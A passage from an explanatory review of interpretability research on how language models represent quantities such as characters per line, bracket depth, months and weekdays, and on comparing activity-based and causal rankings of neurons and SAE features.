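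Another test changed only the input text. Some of the heads that count from the last line break also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that list code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example, those heads attended to it, and the model no longer favored a line break. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and they tended to be the ones the heads attended to.

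Together, these results are strong evidence that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. None of the interventions changed the ten features one at a time, so the results are not evidence that the model divides the count into ten ranges.

### Open models and misleading descriptions

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated much of the analysis on open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted at most 20 percent of the line breaks, while the best Gemma-2 model predicted 78 percent. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since a Pythia model with 410 million parameters predicted 64 percent, far more than the largest GPT-2, which is several times bigger. In the better models, three principal components accounted for 94 to 98 percent of the variance between positions, so the curve was somewhat simpler than in Claude.

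The features of existing SAEs were then ranked by between-value variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, the top 20 features had peaks spread over almost the whole line. One Llama feature peaked near character 62, and one Gemma feature peaked near character 69.

Researchers usually learn what an SAE feature represents from a description that a language model writes after reading the texts that activate the feature most. Sinii and Balagansky report that these descriptions often matched the features' position tuning only partly, though they don't say how many failed. The method is poorly suited to such features because the texts that activate a feature for character 62 may have nothing else in common, and a reader can't see the shared property without counting characters from the last line break.

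Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features in Claude that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but they couldn't tell them apart by reading examples. The differences became clear only when they plotted the features against known quantities in artificial text. One family tracked how much room was left on a line that had ended early. This helps predict the first word of the next line, which must have been too long to fit in that room. A researcher who searched a dictionary of features by their descriptions would probably have filed all of these under "newline".

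The features were still useful for discovery. The team had first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities the model represented separately or which tokens to examine.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found the curve in Llama-3.1-8B without an SAE, using probes and PCA. Three components accounted for 96.8 percent of the variance between counts. Ablating them sharply increased the model's line-breaking errors, while ablating three random directions had little or no effect.

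Their other results suggest that the helix is only part of the mechanism. Ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, although individual tokens fit an ideal helix only slightly better, with R² rising from 0.69 to 0.73. When Todd and colleagues instead trained the model only to make the helix neater, R² rose to 0.93 and the error fell to 7.3. But copying the neater helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Both kinds of training must have changed something outside the helix's three dimensions.

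### Capture, tiling and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives a more general account of how SAEs represent such curves. A manifold, in this context, is a smooth curve or surface on which a model's activations for some quantity lie. An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group S of dictionary entries can rebuild every point on it to within a small error ε:

‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x on the manifold, summing over the entries i in S

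Here dᵢ is the direction of entry i and zᵢ is its strength. The group may have no more entries than the manifold has dimensions, so a helix needs three. In tiling, by contrast, different entries cover different parts of the manifold. In the cleanest case, which the researchers call shattering, these parts barely overlap. In dilution, several redundant entries cover each part, and the groups for neighboring parts overlap heavily.

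The researchers prove a condition under which capture is guaranteed. Suppose the manifold lies in k dimensions and the dictionary contains k entries that span exactly those dimensions. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between any two entries in the dictionary. If the SAE rebuilds the manifold accurately and

μ < 1 / (2k − 1)

then an ideal method for choosing entries will capture it. In plain words, the right entries have to exist, and no other entry may resemble them closely enough to take their place. The limit is 0.2 for a helix in three dimensions and 0.09 for a curve in six. It applies to every pair of entries, so two near-copies anywhere in the dictionary break the condition, although capture may still happen without it.

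The ideal method can also use negative strengths, which most SAEs can't. With nonnegative strengths, two entries cover only a wedge of a plane. An SAE needs at least three entries to cover a full circle around its zero point, and the sparsest codes use at most two of them at a time. Some division of the circle therefore results from the SAE's design.

The researchers tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Each test activation was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 entries and allowed between 3 and 25 entries to be active at once. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active entries. With more, they showed dilution, meaning that redundant entries responded to each point.

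The optimum of four active entries is puzzling because four of these shapes occupy about ten dimensions on average, which four entries can't span. Entries belonging to the same shape were easiest to group at 8 to 16 active entries, which is closer to the number that should be needed to capture the shapes.

None of the five SAE designs tested on Llama-3.1-8B achieved compact capture. For quantities such as temperature, age and color, the researchers added SAE entries one by one and measured how much of the quantity's manifold each group could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of entries exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, so they classify these SAEs as diluted.

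Tuning curves for years show that most of the SAEs had some features that responded to a particular final digit, peaking every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. A search for rising or falling responses would have missed the periodic features.

Claude's ten count features look much tidier than this, perhaps partly because Gurnee and colleagues kept only features with smooth curves. They also describe three features whose overlap resembles dilution. All three are active over the same range, about 20 to 45 characters, but one responds at all line widths, another mainly on long lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

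### Finding the features that belong together

If a quantity is spread over many features, researchers need a way to find the whole group. Clustering features with similar directions can fail to do this. The features that span a captured manifold may be perpendicular to each other, and the features for distant parts of a tiled manifold may point in different directions.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* proposes using the pattern of joint activity instead. Let sᵢ be 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't. The researchers fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

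p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active. After accounting for all the other features, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Either sign can indicate that the two features belong to the same manifold.

| | Size of the group | Features active at one value | Couplings within the group |
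|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the number of dimensions | The whole group | Positive |
| Shattering | Much larger | One or a few | Negative |
| Dilution | Much larger | Overlapping subgroups | Mixed |

The researchers compared five measures on nine features, three each for color, weekday and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability that one feature is active given that another is separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity of directions and ordinary correlation between activations failed to separate them.

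Nine features are a very small test, but the method also worked on a full dictionary. It recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, and one that nobody had been looking for, which tracked uncertainty in scientific measurements.

The researchers regard this kind of grouping as a workaround, because dilution mixes positive and negative couplings and blurs the groups. Rare features add another difficulty. If two features are each active on one token in a thousand, they would coincide by chance only once in a million tokens, so a complete lack of overlap means little without several million tokens of data.

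### Four ordered quantities in Gemma and Qwen

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether the findings about line length extend to other ordered quantities. They studied a token's nesting depth in brackets, the indentation depth of Python code, a cell's position in a table, and a number's order of magnitude. They used two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, but only the Gemma models had existing SAEs.

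For each quantity, they kept only features active on more than 5 percent of tokens and ranked them by between-value variance. They called a feature selective if the peak of its tuning curve was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if the curve went roughly in one direction, either up or down. The table shows the top 20 features at the layer with the largest number of selective features.

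| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B: selective | Gemma-2-2B: monotonic | Gemma-2-9B: selective | Gemma-2-9B: monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Indentation | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Table row | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Order of magnitude | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Bracket depth came closest to the pattern in Claude. Its features included a detector for text outside all brackets, a feature that rose steadily with depth, and features that peaked at particular depths. For order of magnitude, the tuning curves were erratic, and none of the top 20 features was monotonic at any layer examined.

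The models may still have a monotonic code for magnitude. Linear probes predicted magnitude on held-out data with an R² of about 0.54 in both Gemma models, so some weighted sum of activations rises with magnitude. The SAE may have split that direction among many features, or the monotonic features may have ranked below the top 20. Bassi and Tomar also defined magnitude by the number of digits, so a feature that responds to particular numbers would have an irregular curve. The monotonic neurons that Wu and colleagues found in Gemma models were MLP neurons and covered only the numbers 1 to 40.

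The counts of selective features aren't directly comparable between quantities. Bracket depth has 11 values, so a feature equally active at three depths and inactive at the rest peaks at 3.7 times its mean and passes. Indentation has only six values, so a feature equally active at two of them and inactive at the rest peaks at exactly 3 times its mean and fails. The filter for rare activity also affects the counts by removing features that respond only to an uncommon value, which are the ones that would tile the far end of a range.

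The researchers also applied PCA to the average activation at each value. For bracket depth, one component accounted for more than 90 percent of the variance in mid-to-late layers of all three models, and they describe the result as a one-dimensional manifold. But in the Gemma-2-2B layer they plot, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, and only depth 0 differed clearly. When all the averages but one coincide, a single component explains all of the variance even if the rest are in no order. Probes for exact depth were right on at most 57 percent of held-out tokens, which also suggests that the models separate "inside" from "outside" better than they separate one depth from another.

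Bassi and Tomar caution that an average can hide several peaks in the distribution of activations at a single value of the quantity. Suppose a feature's activation at depth 3 is 0 on half the tokens and 2 on the other half. Its average is 1, the same as for a feature whose activation is always 1. The halves might correspond to code and ordinary prose, and the tuning curve would describe neither. The same caution applies to Claude's count features, since some of them depend on the line width as well as the count. Plotting individual activations at each value would reveal such cases.

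To test whether the main directions held the information, the researchers took the top three components for each quantity and replaced their values with those from a token with a different label. In Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the probe's accuracy on indentation from 93 to 43 percent, while swapping three random directions had no real effect. This confirms that the probe's information lies in the top components, but the researchers didn't test whether the swap changed the text the model produced.

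### Does the tiling belong to the network?

An SAE can produce tiling even when the data has no separate parts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points spread around a circle. As they enlarged the dictionary, the SAEs divided the circle into more and shorter arcs, and the training loss kept falling until there were dozens of arcs.

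The sparsity penalty causes this, and it also favored detectors for single values over the invented units A, B and C. In the example with two perpendicular features, representing the point halfway between them takes two strengths of 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while a new entry that points at it takes a strength of only 1.

If this continued without limit, common quantities could use up most of a dictionary. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million entries used nearly all of them for one common manifold and found only about 3 million features. This happens when dividing a common manifold more finely keeps reducing the loss more than adding the next rare feature would.

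When the points also varied in their distance from the center, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra entries early on and did not tile the circle. A likely reason is that an entry needs a threshold to respond only to a short arc, and no single threshold selects the same short arc at every distance. With a threshold of 0.9, an entry responds to points within 26 degrees of its direction at a distance of 1, to points within 63 degrees at a distance of 2, and to none at 0.5. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is closer to real models. For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length of the activation in the count subspace as the model's confidence, so some variation in length is likely.

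In Claude, dictionaries of different sizes learned count features with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the division is in some sense natural and that larger dictionaries don't keep splitting the ranges. The similarity is good evidence against continued splitting in this case, but weaker evidence that the ranges come from the model itself, because dictionaries trained with a similar objective on the same activations could share the same bias.

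*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compared different SAE designs in Llama. The directions they learned matched only weakly, but each SAE's features, taken together, gave very similar positions along a given manifold. For weekdays, the borders between features followed each design's assumptions, with TopK dividing the space by angle and the L1 design using flat boundaries. This suggests that the manifold comes from the network and that the SAE largely determines where one feature ends and the next begins.

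However, some tiling appears without any SAE. Claude's boundary heads peak at different distances from the end of the line, and the heads that first compute the count also specialize in different ranges of the count. These heads are components of the network, as are the MLP neurons with bell-shaped tuning to number. The residual stream has no comparable components that divide it into ten separate parts.

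A direct test would be to train the same kind of dictionary on artificial activations generated along the measured curve, with realistic noise and variation in length. If the ten ranges reappeared, the shape of the curve and the sparsity penalty would be enough to explain them.

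## Ranking neurons by activity and by causal effect

Researchers chose most of the neurons and features described so far because their activations varied with number or line length. If they ablated them at all, they did so afterwards. Researchers can instead rank units by their estimated effect on the output. Several studies have ranked units in the same networks both ways, and the top units often differ.

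### Class-selective units in image networks

An early comparison used networks that classify images. A class-selective unit responds much more to one class, such as dogs, than to the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity as

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its average for all the other classes. A unit with averages of 6 and 2 scores 0.5, and a unit active for only one class scores 1. The index underrates units that respond to several classes. With ten equally common classes, a unit that responds with 1 to five of them and 0 to the rest scores only 0.38. It conveys a full bit about the class, though, while a unit active for a single class scores 1 and conveys 0.47 bits.

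Morcos and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the network's test loss rose. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information predicted the rise in loss about as poorly, so the result doesn't depend on the flaws of the selectivity index.

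Zeroing one unit can mislead if another unit carries the same information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing the training instead. They added the network's average selectivity to the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α · average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In one network, negative values of α cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of test accuracy, or by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percent. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percent. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

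A network therefore doesn't need class-selective units to classify images. But an ordinary network that has such units may still rely on them, because the networks in this experiment could learn a different solution from the start. The units' importance may also change during training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating them does more damage early on than later.

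Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations but measured the loss of accuracy in each class separately. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of places, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Across units, selectivity predicted the largest loss in any one class well but the overall loss poorly. Chance always somewhat inflates the largest of 365 changes, but with 200 test images per class, it is unlikely to explain a drop of 23 points.

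The results of the two ablation studies are compatible, because damage to two classes barely changes an average over 365. Whether a neuron's activity predicts its importance therefore depends partly on which output the researcher measures.

### Eight scores for grouping neurons

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared activity and effect on a much larger scale. They looked for groups of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work together on many different prompts, without deciding in advance what the groups should do.

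For each of ten million prompts, they scored every neuron at the last token by the size of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then linked pairs that appeared together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. A standard graph-clustering algorithm divided the linked neurons into communities of up to 128.

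They then tested the communities on new prompts by zeroing neurons at the last token and comparing the model's next-token probabilities before (p) and after (q):

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p / q)

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of one word and the intervention halves that word's probability, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.7.

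A community explains a prompt if it meets three conditions within the same set of layers. Removing the community must change the prediction by at least 0.7. Keeping the community while removing the other MLP neurons in those layers must change it by at most 0.2. Removing both the community and those other neurons must change it by at least 0.7. This last condition excludes layers that the prediction hardly needs, where any group would seem to be enough. The tests leave in place 17 neurons that rank near the top on a large share of all prompts.

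One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that start with a vowel more likely after the article "an". On random prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four of the spared neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer for only 10.3 percent of all held-out prompts.

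In a smaller run with one million prompts, they replaced the score and left the tests unchanged.

| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, for the model's top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, for the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, for the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
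| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

The three scores without a gradient did no better than shuffled communities, but this is a strict test of ranking by activity. Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled communities by taking the successful communities from the best score and exchanging neurons between them within each layer. Every neuron in the shuffled communities had therefore already ranked high for its effect on some predictions. Groups of neurons drawn from the whole model would probably have explained less.

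Ranking by activity may have failed because many active neurons have little to do with the next token. Some may hold information that the model uses only for later tokens, which these tests don't measure. A less likely explanation is that a few neurons are highly active on almost any text and fill the top five places. Standardizing the activations should remove that advantage, but it didn't help.

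Ranking by gradient alone has the opposite weakness. A nearly inactive neuron can have a large gradient, since the output would change a lot if the neuron became active, but zeroing it changes almost nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the activation removes such neurons from the top of the list and raises coverage from 6.31 to 9.94 percent. The choice of output makes much less difference.

Effects can also make a group of neurons easier to describe. A language model classified about a fifth of the communities as suppressing a word that the model being studied would otherwise overuse. One pair of neurons suppresses "fraction". Removing the pair raised the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 0.21 to 0.74. The texts on which such a community matters may have little in common, so its function would be hard to guess from the inputs alone, but it becomes clear when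 predictions with and without the community are compared.

### Removing the lowest-ranked weights

A good ranking should also put the components that matter least at the bottom. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on rows of weights. Each row of a weight matrix computes one number in a layer's output, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million such rows in its attention and MLP layers. The researchers ranked all of them in a single list, zeroed the lowest-ranked 30 percent, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

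Their activity score was the average size of a row's output. One of their attribution scores was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over steps from zero to the actual value, here 16 of them:

effect ≈ a · (average of ∂M/∂a between 0 and a)

The average corrects errors from using the gradient at only one point. For the invented unit B in a network that squares 2B + C, it gives the true effect of 16 instead of 32. Another attribution score, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and divides credit among contributing units, one layer at a time.

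The table also shows how stable each ranking was, as the rank correlation between scores from 8 text samples and scores from 128.

| Score | Stability | Perplexity, lowest 5% removed | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 13.3 | 97.8 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 71.3 | 830 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 4,175 | 139,874 |
| Weight size × input activity | 0.9998 | 77,800 | 360,083 |
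| Random | – | 5,647 | 762,286 |

The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6. Llama has about 128,000 tokens to choose from, so a perplexity of 139,874 is worse than giving every token the same probability. At that level the model no longer works, so the difference between mean activation and random removal means little. Integrated gradients did far better, but average accuracy on eight language tasks still fell from 67 to 38 percent, compared with a fall to 30 percent with mean activation. In the other four models tested, integrated gradients gave perplexities from 135 to 993 and mean activation gave at least 65,900.

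Mean activation nevertheless produced the more stable ranking, though a ranking can be stable without measuring importance. For example, ranking neurons by the size of their weights uses no text, so the ranking can't vary between samples, but removing the lowest-ranked 30 percent raised perplexity to about a million.

Mean activation may fail partly because it ranks rows from all layers in one list. Typical activations differ between layers, so this ranking can remove nearly all the rows from some layers while leaving others intact. As a control, Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as integrated gradients would, but picked the rows within each layer at random. Perplexity was 1,301, compared with 762,286 for rows drawn at random from the whole model. On a logarithmic scale, about 70 percent of the advantage of integrated gradients over random removal came from how many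 rows it removed from each layer. When they repeated the control with relevance propagation's layer counts, removing random rows gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 from removing the rows that relevance propagation chose.

The experiment is strong evidence against using mean activation to compare rows from different layers. It is weaker evidence about comparing rows within one layer, because the researchers did not try mean activation with a better division between layers.

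The summary measure can also hide the failure. It is the perplexity after removing the highest-ranked rows minus the perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked ones. Mean activation scores a large positive 790,875, even though removing either set destroys the model. The perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked rows is more useful.

### Neurons for Chinese and English

The results are less one-sided for language-specific neurons. Wu and colleagues also looked for Chinese and English neurons in the same 17 models, using 44 Chinese sentences and their English translations. They used 32 of the pairs to rank the neurons and the other 12 to test them. They ranked neurons by gradient times activation, this time taking the gradient of the prediction error. They then zeroed the top-ranked neurons for one language and measured the loss in both. They counted a language as selective in a model if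 zeroing its neurons raised the loss significantly more in that language than in the other.

They then ranked the neurons of nine models by activity instead. To score each neuron, they took its strongest activation in every sentence, averaged these values for each language, and subtracted one average from the other.

| Ranking | Models tested | Chinese selective | English selective |
|---|---|---|---|
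| Gradient × activation | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Activation difference | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Someone who used only gradient times activation would conclude that models keep Chinese, but not English, in separate neurons. The activity ranking shows no such contrast. The two rankings cover different sets of models, but this can't explain the change for English, because gradient times activation found only five selective models in total.

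Part of the contrast may arise because Chinese predictions are easier to disrupt. Ablating any important neurons would then hurt Chinese more, which would raise the selectivity of the Chinese neurons and lower that of the English neurons by the same amount. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ablating the English neurons hurt Chinese more than English, giving a selectivity of −4.2, compared with +8.8 for the Chinese neurons. Adding the two values cancels any general difference in how easily the languages are disrupted. The sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, so the two groups of neurons do differ in which language they affect. With only 12 test sentences per language, the finer differences between models are uncertain.

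Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, found a different pattern in Llama-2-7B. They compared LAPE, which selects neurons by how likely they are to be active in each language, with a method that uses relevance propagation. The second method selects neurons whose relevance in one language is concentrated in a small share of the inputs, rather than those with the highest average relevance. The table shows how many percentage points the model's score on a test in the target language fell when they zeroed the selected neurons.

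| Target language | Activity (LAPE) | Random neurons | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 3.3 | 11.0 |
| Chinese | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Vietnamese | −1.1 | 1.2 | 14.9 |

Zeroing the neurons chosen by activity did less damage than zeroing random ones in all three languages. Perhaps neurons active mainly in one language are seldom active at all, so removing them has little effect. The relevance-based selection found important neurons for English and Vietnamese, but they were not very specific to those languages. Zeroing its English neurons also lowered performance by 6.7 points in Chinese and 9.1 in Vietnamese.

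For Chinese, the relevance-based selection did worse than chance, although Chinese was the easier language to isolate in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. The test left little room to detect an effect, because the intact model answered only 35 percent of the Chinese questions correctly and guessing among four options gives 25 percent.

### SAE features that detect a concept and features that produce it

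Researchers usually choose features from a sparse autoencoder by reading the texts that activate them. This can be a poor way to choose features for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push the model's output toward a concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) therefore score a feature's input and output roles separately.

Both scores start from a list of 20 tokens. A feature has a direction in the residual stream, and multiplying this direction by the weights that the model uses to produce its output shows which tokens the feature would favor if it acted on the output directly. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in the list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions.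 They compute

P = (1 − rank / number of tokens in the vocabulary) · probability

for that token, and subtract the value of P without the amplification.

In a sample of 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, those in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features in any layer scored high on both.

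One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of practically zero. Amplifying it slightly had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22, whose list consisted of forms of "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

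The hair feature may still detect something despite its input score of 0. A language model predicts the next token, so a feature that promotes "hair" is most useful on the token before it, which is usually some other word. A feature could score high on both measures only if it responded to certain words and promoted those same words. Part of the separation between the two kinds of feature therefore follows from the definitions. A feature also needs characteristic tokens to score high on either measure. Claude's features for the number of characters in a line would probably score low on both, although the model uses the curve they describe.

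Filtering by output score improved steering. Without a filter, the generated texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list. Using only features that scored above 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Using only features from later layers, without filtering by score, raised the average to about 0.8.

This measure counts the same tokens that define the output score, so the public benchmark AxBench gives a more independent test. It uses a language model to rate whole responses for how fluent they are and how well they express the concept and follow the instruction. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 (86 percent) in layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 (21 percent) in layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but on AxBench that figure compares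 their filtered features with the benchmark's published results for autoencoders, and their unfiltered features had already scored higher than those results. The filter also drops every concept whose feature has a low output score, so the remaining concepts may be easier.

### Whether a causal test favors causal scores

Gradient times activation estimates the effect of setting a unit to zero, and most of these experiments then set units to zero. To some extent, they check an estimate against the quantity it estimates, so we should expect the score to do well. Integrated gradients gives a closer estimate, which is exact when only one unit changes, apart from the error due to using a finite number of steps.

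This agreement is not guaranteed. The estimates describe small changes or single units, while Eswar and colleagues removed about 400,000 rows at once and tested the model on new text. Relevance propagation also assigns credit for the output, but its choice of rows within layers was worse than random.

Some of the tests also measure more than the criterion used for selection. Shilov and colleagues required a community to preserve the prediction after they had removed almost everything else in its layers, which a large individual effect doesn't guarantee. The AxBench ratings measure the quality of whole responses, and the causal filter still improved them, though only modestly in layer 31. In the language experiment by Wu and colleagues, ablating neurons chosen by activity had selective effects for English in more models than ablating neurons chosen by the causal score.

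Zeroing many weights may also put a model into a state that never occurred in training, so the damage could reflect this general disruption instead of the importance of the weights. Eswar and colleagues answer that they removed the same number of rows under every ranking. A general disruption would affect the results for all the rankings, so the differences between them must depend on which rows are missing. This is a good answer for comparing scores, but the perplexities may still exaggerate how much the intact model depends on those rows.

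The objection is right that the results rank the scores for one purpose. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, show how much the purpose can matter. They gave five models a short record with a website's name and its IP address, and asked for one of the two. They found the attention heads that mattered most for copying the answer, then ranked the individual dimensions of those heads' outputs in two ways. The causal ranking used how much the probability of the correct answer fell when they set a dimension to zero. The activity ranking used information gain, which is the mutual information between a dimension's activation, sorted into eight bins, and whether the prompt asked about such a record or asked an arithmetic question.

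The two rankings had the same top dimension in only one of the five models. In three others, the top dimensions differed but were in the same head, though one of these models had only one head. In the fifth, they were in different heads. The disagreement might be partly accidental. Network records are easy to tell from arithmetic questions, so many dimensions may have had nearly the same information gain, with small differences deciding which came first.

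A unit can matter for producing an answer and still be a poor detector of the type of prompt. In Qwen3-8B, the dimension with the largest causal effect separated retrieval prompts from other prompts with a score of 0.665, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Random dimensions averaged 0.63 within the same head and 0.73 across the model, while the whole head scored 1.

### Uses of activity-based ranking

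For detection, it makes sense to choose units by how well their activity separates the cases and to test them on new data. When Kadir and colleagues moved to network records from another source, detectors built on a single causally chosen dimension scored between 0.29 and 0.87, although four of the five had scored at least 0.97 on records of the original kind. Detectors that read whole heads still scored at least 0.97.

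Activity can also predict what a unit affects, even when it doesn't predict how much. Knowing that a unit responds to beds was enough to guess that removing it would hurt bedroom recognition. Ranking units by how much their removal changes overall accuracy would have put that unit among hundreds of others with almost no effect.

Activity scores also take little compute, because they need only a forward pass, whereas integrated gradients needed 16 backward passes in the experiment by Eswar and colleagues. Researchers also don't have to pick an output in advance, so activity scores suit a first look at a quantity whose role in the model is unknown.

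A causal score does not measure the shape of a unit's tuning curve. To learn how a model represents a quantity, researchers can rank units by causal effect and then plot the activity of the top units against that quantity.

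## How Llama adds months, weekdays and numbers

Language models can often answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Researchers who looked for prominent structure in the activations found the months arranged in a circle, which suggested that a model moves around the circle to reach the answer. But when researchers looked for the activity that determines the answer in Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

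### Circles of weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched sparse autoencoders for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped dictionary entries with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results using PCA. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months.

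The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers moved the activation at the starting day's token to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

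The model therefore reads the starting day from the circle, but that doesn't explain how it adds two days. Small networks trained only on addition that wraps around, as on a clock, can add by rotation. For example, if months are 30 degrees apart, August is at 240 degrees, and adding six months turns it another 180 to 420. That is the same position as 60 degrees, which is February. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer in Mistral, so they suggested that large models might use a similar algorithm. This circle appeared only after they had subtracted everything that the starting day and the number of days could explain separately.

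*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) later found that the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B works more like seven separate points than a continuous ring. Moving an activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer barely changed the output near each weekday but changed it quickly in between. Adding a time of day to the prompt shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as adding "very rainy" did, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. These results are evidence against the idea that the gaps between weekdays represent times of day, but not against rotation, which needs only seven positions.

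### Distributed alignment search

When a variable is spread over several neurons, changing one of them may not be enough to change the variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a two-neuron network that decides whether two inputs are both true. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes them. The network answers "true" if the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

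When the inputs are false and true, the neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94. When both inputs are true, the values are 0.60 and 1.28. Suppose a researcher tries to make the first input true by patching, which here means copying the first neuron's value from the second run into the first run. The sum is now 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, each axis carries one input, and copying the value on the first axis gives the right answer.

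Distributed alignment search learns such axes by training. The researcher first proposes which variables the model uses, such as a starting month, an offset and an answer. This hypothesis predicts the result of copying each variable between prompts. For example, copying the starting month from "three months after January" into "one month after July" should give February. Copying the offset should give October, and copying the answer should give April. The intervention is

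h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where h_o is the activation for the prompt being changed and h_c is the activation for the other prompt. The k columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. Rᵀh_o and Rᵀh_c are the activations' coordinates along those directions, so the formula replaces k coordinates and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the outputs match the predictions. The score is the share of new prompt pairs on which they match.

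### From August to 14 to February

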